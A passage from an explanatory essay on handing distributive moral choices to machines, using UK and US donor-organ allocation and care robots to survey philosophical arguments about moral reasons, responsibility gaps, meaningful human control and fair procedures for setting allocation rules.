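# Delegating Distributive Moral Choices to Machines: Care Robots and the Allocation of Donor Organs

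## Care robots, organ allocation rules and the choices handed to them

A *distributive choice* is a decision about who receives a good or service when not everyone who needs it can have it. Medicine involves many such choices, including who gets donor organs (the best-known case), intensive-care beds, vaccine in the first weeks of a pandemic and a nurse's spare half-hour on a busy ward. Doctors and committees used to make these choices themselves, but computers now do part of the work. Transplant services in the United Kingdom and the United States use software to rank patients whenever a donor organ becomes available. Engineers have also built robots to help look after ill and older people, and a robot that looks after more than one person has to help one of them first.

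### Care robots

A *care robot* is a physical machine that helps look after ill, disabled or older people and does at least part of its task without a person steering it. Most care robots in ordinary use do one narrow job. Paro, a robotic seal from Japan, moves and makes sounds when a person with dementia strokes it. Tabletop companions chat with people who live alone and remind them to drink water or take their tablets. Mechanical arms spoon food to people who cannot lift a fork, and wheeled robots carry linen and medicines along hospital corridors. Lifting a person out of bed, which can strain carers' backs, has proved much harder to automate.

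Even a device that reminds patients to take their medication raises a moral question. Suppose a woman refuses her tablets. The machine can remind her again in an hour, stop reminding her, or alert a nurse, and each option strikes a different balance between her safety and her wishes. The manufacturer usually sets that balance in advance. Researchers have also built prototypes that weigh the duty to protect a patient against the duty to respect her wishes in each case. Such a machine is an *artificial moral agent*, meaning one designed to take moral considerations into account when deciding what to do.

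### How an organ offer reaches a patient

Most donor organs come from people who have died in hospital. In the UK a specialist nurse first talks to the family, because donation goes ahead only with the family's support. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), the public body that runs the system, reports that 57% of families agreed in 2025/26, down from 69% in 2020/21. Clinicians then record the donor's blood group, size and tissue type and the state of each organ. Software compares these details with the waiting list, removes patients the organ cannot suit, and sorts the rest by an *allocation rule*, a published procedure for ranking candidates for a scarce good. Staff offer the organ to the hospital treating the patient at the top. The surgeon there considers the organ and the patient's condition that day, then accepts or declines. If the surgeon declines, the offer moves down the list.

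According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, livers have been matched nationally since 2018 instead of regionally. A central hub now makes the offers that donation nurses used to make. The scheme ranks most adults by their Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), which is predicted survival with a transplant minus predicted survival without one.

The software's list does not always determine who receives an organ. Ashleigh Tucker, a 26-year-old from Coventry whose story NHS Blood and Transplant published in August 2026, received a heart intended for a patient on the super-urgent list who was too sick for surgery. The hospital then needed a match who lived close by.

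The American process is similar. HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees transplantation, describes one secure national database that transplant staff use to match candidates with organs. According to Donate Life America (2026), the matching takes into account blood type, body size, how sick the patient is, distance from the donor, tissue type and time on the list. The term "waiting list" is slightly misleading. The *Media resources* page of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit that has served the US system for decades, instead describes the list as a giant pool of patients. This fits better because each organ produces its own ranking, and the patient at the top for one kidney may be far from the top for the next.

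NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) records 8,280 people on the UK's active transplant list on 31 March 2026, including 6,813 waiting for a kidney and 570 for a liver. Surgeons carried out 4,602 transplants in the preceding year, 953 of them with organs from living donors. At that rate, the kidney list amounts to more than two years of kidney transplants, and the liver list to about seven months of liver transplants. Dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, can keep a person with failed kidneys alive for years. Nothing comparable exists for livers, so people leave that list sooner, through transplant or death.

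The UK transplant waiting list has grown since the spring. Kidney Care UK's *Kidney transplant patients will now get double matched blood* reports 7,203 people waiting for a kidney in August 2026, including 138 children, and Eastern Eye's *NHS seeks more south Asian organ donors as waiting list grows* gives a total of more than 8,500. The official counts all exclude suspended patients, who are registered but temporarily cannot receive an offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of donor and transplant activity* reports 3,883 suspended patients in March 2025, in addition to 8,096 active ones. Last year 434 people died waiting and 899 came off the list because their health had worsened.

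In the United States, UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* reports more than 100,000 people waiting, and Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that about 94,000 people need a kidney. These are counts at one moment, whereas the national network and its registry, OPTN/SRTR, counted 167,230 people who were on a list at some point in 2024. A fact sheet for donation campaigners, *National Donate Life Month 2026 Donation & Transplantation Statistics* (2026), gives both 13 deaths a day and more than 5,600 a year among those waiting. The two figures do not quite agree (13 a day is about 4,700 a year), but either one shows what is at stake in how a list is ordered.

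### Serving one person and choosing among several

A person's *best interests* are what is best for that person, all things considered, whether or not they can say what that is. They can be hard to work out, since a woman who refuses her tablets may have a good reason or may be confused. But the question concerns only her, and a better answer for her leaves nobody else worse off.

The same robot might serve a home with two residents. One has dementia and settles only when the robot stays beside her for most of an hour. The other forgets to eat unless something prompts him. At noon, it is in each resident's best interests to have the robot's company. If the robot's only instruction is to do what is best for the person in front of it, it has no way to choose between them. If it stays with whoever called first, its designers have made a distributive choice without noticing.

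Transplant medicine handles the conflict by dividing the labour. The allocation rule ranks everyone, and the surgeon who receives the offer decides only whether this organ is good for this patient. This division does not always hold. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, report that some American transplant centres had temporarily altered their patients' state of health, or misrepresented it, to get them organs. A doctor who does that may serve her own patient well, to the detriment of a stranger further down the list. Their other example involves no dishonesty. A patient may need a heart, lungs and a liver together. The triple transplant is plainly best for that patient, but the same organs could save three people if surgeons transplanted them separately.

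### Principles for sharing out a scarce good

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel worked in bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health, and their paper sorts the usual allocation principles into four families of two. It begins by rejecting the common idea that organs can be allocated by "medical need" on biological grounds alone. A doctor can use biology to estimate how long a patient will probably live with a new kidney, but how much that length of life should count is a question of value.

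The paper also distinguishes *insufficient* principles, which ignore something that matters, from *flawed* principles, which count something that does not. An insufficient principle may still belong in a mixture, but a flawed one spoils any mixture that contains it.

One family of allocation principles treats people equally. Because a kidney can't be usefully divided, equality here means equal chances, which a lottery provides. A lottery is quick and hard to corrupt, but it ignores how much each person would benefit. Most people find it absurd to draw lots between someone who would gain 40 years and someone who would gain four months. Persad and colleagues class first come, first served, which looks like a natural lottery, as flawed in practice because well-off people hear of openings sooner, travel faster and can put themselves on several lists.

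Another family of principles gives priority to the worst off, who can be defined by their present condition or by their whole life. Sickest-first treats those who will die soonest without help, while youngest-first treats those who have had the least life. A third approach maximises total benefit, by saving either the most lives or the most years of life. The remaining family promotes or rewards social usefulness. Instrumental value gives priority to people for what they will do, as when vaccine goes first to the workers who make it, and reciprocity gives priority for what people have already done, such as donating an organ. Social usefulness has a bad history in this field. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle weighed social worth when they allotted scarce dialysis machines and favoured parents and church-goers, which led two critics to write that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a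 Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure".

### Two patients and one kidney

These principles can favor different patients. Suppose one donor kidney becomes available and is suitable for both Ruth and Owen. Ruth is 61, has waited five years, and gave a kidney to her brother when she was 35. She can expect to live 4 more years without a transplant and 11 with one, a gain of 7. Owen is 30 and has waited one year. He can expect to live 14 more years without a transplant and 32 with one, a gain of 18.

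| Principle | What it turns on | Who gets the kidney | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Nothing about either patient | Either, at even odds | Include |
| First come, first served | Years waited: 5 against 1 | Ruth | Exclude |
| Sickest first | Years left without a transplant: 4 against 14 | Ruth | Exclude |
| Youngest first | Age: 61 against 30 | Owen | Include |
| Most lives saved | One transplant either way | A tie | Include |
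| Most life-years | Years gained: 7 against 18 | Owen | Include |
| Instrumental value | Usefulness to others in future | Neither has a claim | Only in some public health emergencies |
| Reciprocity | Past sacrifice | Ruth | Only for irreplaceable people with serious losses |

Ruth should get the kidney on one reading of "help the worst off", and Owen should get it on the other. A transplant service that promised to put the worst off first would therefore still have to tell its programmers which reading to use.

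Persad and his co-authors would lean towards Owen. Their complete lives system gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chance and reduces it for the very young and the old. It also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses a lottery to choose between roughly equal candidates. They reply to the charge of ageism that everyone who is now 65 was once 25, so people all have a turn at the priority given to the young, which would not be true of a priority by sex or race.

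Their case against sickest-first is more open to dispute. They argue that putting the sickest first makes sense when the shortage is temporary and the healthier patient can have the next organ. In a permanent shortage, Owen's turn may never come, or may come only if someone else goes without, so how ill each patient is today is arbitrary. This is a strong objection to using urgency as the only criterion, but a weaker one to using it as one of several, since Ruth's four years are a real measure of how badly off she is, whatever later happens to Owen. The public seems to want a mixture too. Cookson and Dolan, in *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, draw on small-group discussions of four hypothetical patients, in which people appeared to combine need, benefit and equality.

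Any mixture needs weights. A *weight* is a number that fixes how much one consideration, such as urgency, counts against the others in a ranking. Suppose that a service scores benefit as the years gained (7 for Ruth, 18 for Owen) and urgency as 20 minus the years left without a transplant (16 for Ruth, 6 for Owen). It then puts a weight *w* on urgency and 1 − *w* on benefit:

Ruth: 16*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 + 9*w*

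Owen: 6*w* + 18(1 − *w*) = 18 − 12*w*

The two totals are equal when *w* is 11/21, or about 0.52. At a weight of 0.50, Owen gets the kidney by 12 points to 11.5, but at 0.55, Ruth gets it by 11.95 to 11.4. No blood test or survival table can show which weight is right. Persad and colleagues stress that their system is a framework, not an algorithm, so somebody would have to supply numbers like these before a computer could apply it.

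### Degrees of delegation

A machine can apply a distributive rule without choosing it. The *degree of delegation* is how much of a choice people leave to the machine, and it has four levels.

At the lowest level, the machine applies a rule that people set. A transplant service fixes the formula above and a weight of 0.50, doctors enter the figures, and the software adds up the scores and sorts the patients. A faulty program could still deny Owen the kidney he is due, but it does not decide what counts.

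Further up, the machine predicts a quantity that the rule uses. Nobody knows how long Owen will live with a new kidney, so a statistical model estimates it from the records of earlier patients, as the TBS does for livers. People still choose the formula, but the prediction can decide the case. If the model gives Owen 30 years when he would actually live 32, his total falls from 12 to 11 and the kidney goes to Ruth.

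A machine can also learn the weights, usually through *preference elicitation*, which means inferring what people value from their choices between described cases. Researchers might show a few hundred volunteers pairs of patients like Ruth and Owen, then use software to find the value of *w* that best fits the answers. People no longer set the weight directly, but they still decide whose answers to collect and which facts to include in the descriptions. If the researchers left out Ruth's gift to her brother, the volunteers could not give it any weight.

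At the top of the scale, the machine makes the whole choice. A hospital could give both patients' files to a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions asked in ordinary language, and ask who should get the kidney without supplying a rule for deciding. The order of priority would then come from the model's training, and the hospital might be unable to say what that order was.

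The same scale applies to a care robot that serves several residents. It can visit rooms in an order the manager sets, rank residents by predicted risk of falling, learn priorities from what the staff do, or work out for itself who most needs its help.

### Reliance, trust and kinds of ethical agent

*Reliance* is acting on the expectation that something will work, as when a surgeon relies on the box that keeps a liver cold. *Trust*, on many accounts, also involves expecting the trusted party to respond to one's interests. If the box fails, the surgeon is let down, but if a colleague at another hospital has exaggerated a patient's illness to jump the ranking, she would naturally call it betrayal. *Trustworthiness* means deserving trust, and people can overestimate or underestimate it.

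Transplantation depends on trust because the organs come from strangers. Axios reported in January 2026 that the number of kidneys from deceased donors in the US had fallen for the first time in more than a decade. By then, thousands of people had taken themselves off donor registers amid reports of teams removing organs from donors who still showed signs of life. The timing does not prove the cause, and the scandal was about the removal of organs, not the ranking of patients. But an allocation rule that people saw as rigged could plausibly do similar damage. Persad and colleagues ask that an allocation system be open to public understanding and revision as well as just.

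Whether a machine can deserve trust, or only reliance, depends partly on what sort of agent it is. The philosopher James Moor's standard classification, described in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), has four types. An *ethical impact agent* is a machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, like a cash machine that must pay out the right sum. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent*, such as a normal adult human, can do this too and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will.

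Moor allows that implicit and explicit agents may differ only by degree, and allocation software supports this. On balance, "implicit" better describes a program that sorts patients by the formula for Ruth and Owen. The program balances urgency against benefit every time it runs, which seems explicit, but it could add up parcel weights in the same way, and all the ethics is in the formula that people gave it. The care robots that weigh safety against a patient's wishes are attempts at explicit agents.

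Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* holds that a robot can be competent to make a decision and still be the wrong one to make it. Moor proposes to test a robot's competence much as people test one another's, by comparing its decisions with human ones or, better, by asking it for its justifications. But even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, she would justifiably prefer to choose for herself. Moor is more open to delegating a distributive choice, the allocation of disaster relief. The human relief effort was dangerously incompetent after Hurricane Katrina wrecked much of New Orleans in 2005. He suggests that robots might one day send out aid, and decide whom to help first, more competently and fairly than people did, but he does not say who would set their order of priority.

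## Philosophical arguments about delegating moral choices to machines

Some philosophers hold that it could be wrong to let a program allocate donor kidneys even if it always picked the patient whom a wise and well-informed committee would have picked. They object that the program would have no moral reasons for its choices, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for its mistakes, or that good care depends on how someone gives it. Others think machines would allocate kidneys better than committees, because machines are consistent and have no personal ties to patients. Philosophers first made most of these arguments about weapons, driverless cars and care robots. How well the arguments apply to organ allocation depends largely on how much of the decision is delegated.

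### Moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that even a weapon that always picked the right target would not pick it for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war without caring about the people those laws protect. *Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan, 2021) summarises a related objection by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that robots that kill on their own decision express disrespect for the enemy's humanity.

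Applied to Ruth, Owen and the one kidney, the argument runs:

1. Deciding which of them gets the kidney is a moral choice.
2. Whoever makes a moral choice should make it for moral reasons, such as Ruth's urgency or the years Owen stands to gain.
3. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
4. So a machine should not decide who gets the kidney.

Almost everyone agrees that the choice is a moral one, but some philosophers reject the claim that machines lack moral reasons. Functionalists about morality think that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. *Moral zombies*, a paper that argues against treating algorithms as moral agents, says that to meet this standard an algorithm would have to respond appropriately to moral reasons, make decisions that minimise harm, and change its behaviour after criticism and punishment. The paper objects that engineers might never build a full equivalent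 of a human moral agent. Allocation software certainly isn't one, since it would keep sorting by the same formula despite surgeons' objections until a person edited it.

It is less clear that whoever carries out a moral choice needs moral reasons. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* cites Beavers's definition of a moral agent as anything that "does the right thing morally, however determined". That seems too broad. If a surgeon gave Owen the kidney because she disliked Ruth, she would wrong Ruth even if Owen was the right recipient. But Ruth may be owed only a decision that somebody made for good reasons, and that person need not be the one who sorts the list.

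In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), eight researchers answer the same objections separately and often disagree. One of them, the roboticist Alan Winfield, imagines a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. Winfield holds that the passer-by's intention makes the act ethical. A robot that did the same would have no intentions of its own, but he sees it as carrying out its designers' intentions.

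The reply works well when people set the whole rule. If a committee argues about urgency and benefit and settles on a weight of 0.50, the committee makes the moral choice, and the software only applies it.

The argument is weaker when the software also makes predictions. Suppose a model predicts shorter survival for patients from one town because earlier patients from there died sooner. The committee had a moral reason to consider years of life, but nobody had a reason to consider the town. Critics of predictive optimisation, the use of forecasts to make decisions about individuals, make a broader version of this objection. The committee can fix the problem by checking which factors the model uses and removing any it would not defend.

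Winfield's reply is harder to defend when a program learns its weights from people's judgments. Suppose half the volunteers in a study weigh urgency at 0.2, so they would give the kidney to Owen by 15.6 points to 8.8. The other half weigh it at 0.8 and would give it to Ruth by 14.2 to 8.4. A program that averages their weights arrives at 0.5 and gives the kidney to Owen, 12 to 11.5. Every volunteer had reasons, but none of them held the weight that decided the case. A committee could still examine that weight and adopt it for a reason of its own, perhaps as a compromise between two reasonable views. It could not do the same with a large neural network, because nobody can read the network's millions of parameters as a moral position. Ben Byford, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, doubts Winfield's reply because people may be unable to find out what a system built by machine learning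 aims at, whatever its designers intended.

So the reply fails when no person can state and endorse the order of priority. No one can do so when a hospital asks a language model to choose without a rule. The hospital's managers may have a reason to use the model, such as speed, but that isn't a reason to prefer Owen to Ruth.

### Responsibility for what a learning system does

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people who build or operate a machine that learns cannot always predict what it will do, so it's unfair to blame them for it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, goes through the candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime (the programmer, the commanding officer and the weapon itself) and finds none of them suitable. A general version of the argument is:

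1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
2. Nobody can foresee and control everything a learning system does.
3. It makes no sense to hold the system itself responsible.
4. So nobody can fairly answer for some of what it does.
5. Nobody should make life-and-death choices in a way that leaves no one to answer for them.

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* contests the claim about the system itself. It argues that human practices of praise and blame demand less than people think. An agent needs only to be sensitive to approval and disapproval and to behave reliably as society expects, whatever is going on inside it. A program that ranks patients still doesn't meet this weaker standard, because it isn't sensitive to blame. Engineers can retrain it after a bad decision, but that no more makes it sensitive to blame than recalibrating a thermometer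 would. Two of the eight contributors to Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, would not want to weaken the standard anyway, because they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour.

The claim about foresight is true but easy to overstate. Many learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them. A transplant service can train a survival model, freeze it and test it on thousands of simulated patients before it ranks a real one. If the service skips those tests, it can fairly be blamed for the errors they would have revealed, because it could have foreseen them. The argument is stronger for systems that keep learning while in use.

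People also hold one another responsible for things they could not fully foresee or control. Formosa and Ryan borrow Sven Nyholm's example of a dog's owner, who can be legally and even morally responsible for what the dog does without completely controlling it. They add that regulation can fill a gap by assigning liability in advance, as in a proposal to make all users of driverless cars pay a tax or insurance premium to cover the risks they impose. They concede that this may leave a "retribution gap", since people often want to see a particular person punished. Insurance is also limited in organ allocation, because if Ruth loses the kidney because of a faulty model, money will not replace it, and her family will want to know why it happened and whether it could happen to the next patient.

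*Meaningful human control* is a more promising reply because it concerns the system's design, not only who pays afterwards. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to approve each decision. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons concern. *Tracing* requires each outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

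A published formula can meet both conditions. If the committee decides that urgency should count for more and raises its weight to 0.55, the kidney goes to Ruth, so the ranking tracks the committee's reasons. The minutes list the members who chose the weight, and those members can understand what it does. A language model that chooses without a rule has difficulty meeting either condition. Managers can tell it to give urgency more consideration, but they can't be sure how far the ranking will move, and probably no one at the hospital understands the model well enough to answer for the order it produces.

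Having a person in the process is not enough by itself. A surgeon who receives an organ offer can refuse it on her own patient's behalf. But her power to refuse does not help another surgeon's patient who was wrongly ranked fortieth, and she may never know about him.

### The case for building artificial moral agents

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, ask why anyone should build moral machines, whereas objections about reasons and responsibility try to show what is wrong with them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use "artificial moral agent" narrowly, for a robot whose moral reasoning goes beyond safety and happens without a person's input at the time. They reject all the reasons that researchers in the field usually give for building them, and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.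 Winfield points out that nobody was selling such robots. In 2019 the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes.

One of these reasons is that such machines are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, care homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. Therapy dogs work this way, and so does Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and alerts the operator, who decides what to do. Fabio Fossa, in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks Corti is the wrong example because it only supports a person, whereas fully automating a task that requires moral judgement from a person also hands over a moral role. Formosa and Ryan add that a driverless car about to crash has no time to consult anyone. That is a fair point about cars, but it doesn't apply to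 transplants, because a donor liver usually keeps for hours and a committee can debate the allocation rule for years beforehand.

Preventing harm is a better reason to build machines that reason morally. The critics reply that engineers made lift doors and lawnmowers safer with sensors and guards, not moral reasoning, and that if safety is the aim, people should call the machines safe robots. But a safe robot can still do wrong. Fossa imagines a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which safety is not enough: when doing nothing would allow harm, when safety conflicts with something else, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine, and when one person's safety conflicts with another's. They illustrate the last with a robotic triage nurse that has too little medicine for everyone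 who needs it.

The triage nurse is a distributive case, and it shows that making the robot safer cannot settle who goes without. It doesn't show that the robot must do the moral reasoning, because a hospital could publish a triage rule and have the robot apply it. Formosa and Ryan might call such a robot an artificial moral agent, because they set a low bar. They count a car that swerves into the lane with fewer pedestrians, on the principle of maximising total happiness, as a very simple artificial moral agent. By that standard, a program that adds up life-years could also qualify, though it reasons no more than a spreadsheet does. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call an artificial moral agent and partly about who writes the rule.

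Defenders of moral machines also argue that robots are becoming so complicated that their designers can't foresee every situation, so the robots will need ethics of their own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where people use them. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. Erica Neely, in Poulsen and colleagues, replies that a general-purpose machine will meet too many kinds of situation for such restrictions to work. The Andersons say that the ethical principle their system learns governs all its behaviour, including in situations nobody anticipated. Winfield sides with the critics of moral machines, arguing that every robot is somewhat unpredictable in a world with people in it. Organ allocation, like Go, is a narrow task with a fixed set of inputs. Restricting software to this task makes it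 easier to check but does not make it harmless, because a bad allocation can kill someone.

The critics ask what the public is supposed to trust. An algorithm would have to be open to scrutiny, designers would need a code of conduct, and a development process would need standards and certificates. The critics also find it odd to argue both that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and that ethics will make people trust them. Neely answers that people trust one another without perfect transparency or consistency, based on how they usually behave. Winfield doubts that ethical behaviour would raise trust and notes that no field trial had tested it. He thinks explanation matters more. For example, an older woman should be able to ask her robot why it just did something, or what it would do if she forgot her medicine.

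Another hope is that a moral machine could refuse to be misused. The critics give the example of an older person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. It isn't obvious whether bringing it would be misuse or good service. Neely says it depends on what the robot is for. A robot that someone has accepted to look after their health should probably refuse, one that only extends its owner's reach should bring the glass, and in palliative care the pleasure may matter more than the harm. The Andersons would have the robot call the doctor when she has instructed it to. None of this stops people from tampering with the robot's ethics. Winfield and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. An organ allocation formula has the same weakness, since changing one digit of a weight can send a kidney to a different patient.

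The boldest claim is that machines would be better moral reasoners than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" needs a standard of moral truth, and that philosophers disagree about what the moral truths are and how anyone could know them. Alejandro Rosas, in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks this scepticism is misplaced, since few people would dismiss human rights as a fiction. The Andersons are more cautious. They train their system on cases where ethicists agree about the right answer, and they would not let a machine act autonomously in any area without such agreement.

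Specialists in the ethics of organ allocation have no such consensus, so by the standard of two of the field's leading advocates, a machine may apply a rule for ranking patients but should not choose the rule.

The critics also warn that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Adam Poulsen compares this to Socrates' complaint that writing would ruin people's memories, and Neely notes that owning a calculator doesn't stop anyone doing arithmetic. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously and say the risk depends on which tasks people hand over and how often. One machine in a laboratory won't deskill anyone, but a transplant committee that let software set its weights for 20 years might well lose the ability to debate them.

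Finally, building moral machines might teach people about morality. The critics reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason, which depends heavily on emotion and circumstance. Winfield answers that his simple robots let him test a model of ethical behaviour in ways that are hard with human subjects. This is a good reason to study moral machines, but not to deploy them. Organ allocation offers a similar benefit without a moral machine, because a committee that must write down a number for urgency has to face a trade-off it could otherwise leave vague.

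### Good care and the ranking of strangers

Another objection applies even if a machine's choices are backed by good reasons and someone is accountable for them. On this view, good care depends partly on how the carer gives it. A machine cannot care for someone with concern, so its care is lacking even when the result is right.

Mark Coeckelbergh, in his chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), accepts that people who are ill want more than physical treatment, and that the way someone touches and speaks to them is part of what they need. He also distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something, and argues that expert care takes practical skill, which machines lack and which people develop over years of dealing with patients.

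Coeckelbergh asks whether a particular technology encourages careful or careless treatment, and does not conclude that hospitals should ban robots. A nurse can use a machine in a caring way, just as a cook can cook with care using a microwave. He adds that many hospitals treated patients as numbers long before they had robots. This sensible correction turns a general objection into a question about each device. A lifting robot may improve care if it leaves the nurse free to talk, but probably won't if it lets a manager halve the nursing staff.

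In *Carebots and caregivers* (2011), Shannon Vallor argues that people develop virtues such as empathy by looking after others, so a society that gave the work to robots would deprive carers as well as patients. Van Wynsberghe objects to moral machines but has worked out how to design acceptable care robots. As Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, she draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four phases, each of which calls for its own quality: noticing a need (attentiveness), taking responsibility for it (responsibility), doing the work (competence), and seeing how the other person responds (responsiveness).

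Two of Tronto's qualities, attentiveness and responsiveness, apply to organ ranking, even though patients never meet the software and it doesn't replace human touch. The care happens elsewhere, when a nurse talks to the donor's family or a surgeon explains the risks. But a formula can be inattentive, since it considers only the facts its designers chose to include. A good system also needs a way to track how patients respond, including those who never receive an offer. A committee can build both qualities into the rule and its reviews without contact at the bedside.

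An ethics of care is a poor guide to ranking people, because it values close attention to a particular person. The American transplant centres that misrepresented their patients' health were, in a sense, caring for them. Pirni and colleagues give the example of a patient who has guests when the kitchen catches fire, so that the care robot must save either the patient or the guests. They say it seems morally fitting for the robot to consider everyone, but note that people may not want to buy a robot that doesn't put its owner first. Concern for the patient cannot settle this, because the guests have needs as well. The argument from care therefore supports keeping human carers at the bedside, and perhaps also keeping those carers out of the ranking of patients.

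Buying a care robot can itself be a distributive choice. Adam Henschke, also in van Rysewyk and Pontier, argues that when resources are scarce, health services should pay for more nurses, nursing homes and family carers instead of expensive machines that might serve only the very rich.

### Consistency under an unjust rule

Supporters of machines have a strong argument from fairness:

1. A fair allocation treats like cases alike.
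2. Committees often fail to do this, because their members get tired, have favourites and change from one meeting to the next.
3. A program gives the same answer to the same facts every time.
4. So a program allocates more fairly than a committee.

The complaint about committees is hard to deny, and the Seattle dialysis committees are evidence for it. Rosas, in Poulsen and colleagues, attributes the problem to a natural human temptation towards self-interest, nepotism and favouring one's own group. Ryan Tonkens, in van Rysewyk and Pontier, gives the example of assisted dying. Even where it is legal, an eligible patient has to find a willing doctor. A robot would help every eligible patient who asked, so access would not depend on luck.

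The claim about programs holds for software that sorts patients by a fixed formula, but researchers have to test it for a language model, which can answer differently when someone rewords the question.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Suppose a transplant service's program takes five points from every patient who rents their home. Owen rents his home and Ruth owns hers. His score falls from 12 to 7, so the kidney goes to Ruth, who has 11.5. The program treats like cases alike, since every tenant loses five points, but the rule is still unjust. A prejudiced committee might have had a member who objected or who liked Owen, but the program makes no exceptions, so the injustice affects every tenant on the list.

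Consistency does provide a way to find the fault. An auditor can enter Owen's details twice, once as a tenant and once as an owner, and see his place in the ranking change. Nobody can rerun a committee meeting that way. Once the service removes the deduction, every later ranking improves.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins hold that moral consistency is a public good only if people already know the moral truths. This seems too strong. Suppose nobody can tell whether the right weight on urgency is 0.50 or 0.55. Using either weight for everybody is still better than letting a patient's chances depend on which committee meets on the day a kidney arrives. Consistency protects patients from arbitrary differences in how people apply a rule, though it doesn't ensure that the rule itself is right.

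### Fair procedures for choosing the rule

Formosa and Ryan reject the argument that moral disagreement is a reason not to build moral machines at all. They reply that people constantly have to make hard choices despite disagreement. In their view, disagreement affects how such machines should be built, not whether they should be. They leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should decide a machine's ethical settings.

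When a decision concerns only the user, there is often a good case for following the user's values. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a shift from machines that make moral decisions to machines that advise people on them. An artificial moral adviser is impartial and consistent but works from the values of the person using it. That would suit someone deciding whether to have a risky operation. It wouldn't settle who should get a scarce kidney, because Ruth's adviser and Owen's could each give excellent advice and still recommend opposite rules. An adviser that worked from the surgeon's values would in effect leave the decision to the surgeon.

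The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a way to handle such conflicts in the late 1990s, when American health insurers were deciding which treatments to cover. They argue that reasonable people disagree about how to share scarce care, and that no available principle settles the disagreement. Patients still need a decision, so its legitimacy has to come from how people reach it. Daniels and Sabin call their standard *accountability for reasonableness*. A published formula can meet its four conditions much more easily than a language model with no rule can.

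| Condition | A published formula with a weight people chose | A language model with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity: anyone can see the decision and the reasons for it | The service can publish the weight and its reasons | The hospital can publish its question and the answers, but not the rule behind them |
| Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the matter | The committee has to defend counting urgency and benefit | Nobody can be sure which facts moved the ranking |
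| Revision and appeal: people can challenge decisions, and new evidence can change them | Ruth's doctors can dispute a wrong entry or the weight itself | Her doctors can ask again, but have no rule to dispute |
| Enforcement: someone makes sure that the other conditions hold | A regulator can redo the sums | A regulator can only test the model on sample cases |

Learned weights fall between the two. A service can publish them and let people challenge them, but an accurate record of volunteers' preferences is not enough to meet the relevance condition. If volunteers in 1960s Seattle had favoured church-goers, a program trained on their choices would have favoured them too, and a fair procedure would have had to remove that weight. People must therefore still choose the rule, though preference elicitation can inform their choice.

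Daniels and Sabin's argument is weakest where it moves from "no principle settles the matter" to "a fair procedure does". A committee could meet every condition and still pick a bad rule, and much depends on who counts as fair-minded. People who want to count age and people who call this ageist may each think the other side has failed that test. Who takes part also matters, since patients too ill to attend meetings have as much at stake as anyone. Still, the conditions exclude many rules. The five-point deduction for tenants would be difficult to defend once published, because it's hard to think of a reason for it that a tenant should accept.

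Tatjana Kochetkova, writing about machine design in van Rysewyk and Pontier, proposes a similar limit. She would confine medical machines to cases where professional codes of conduct already exist. An allocation rule produced by a fair procedure would give the software something like such a code to follow.

### Trust in robots and in the people around them

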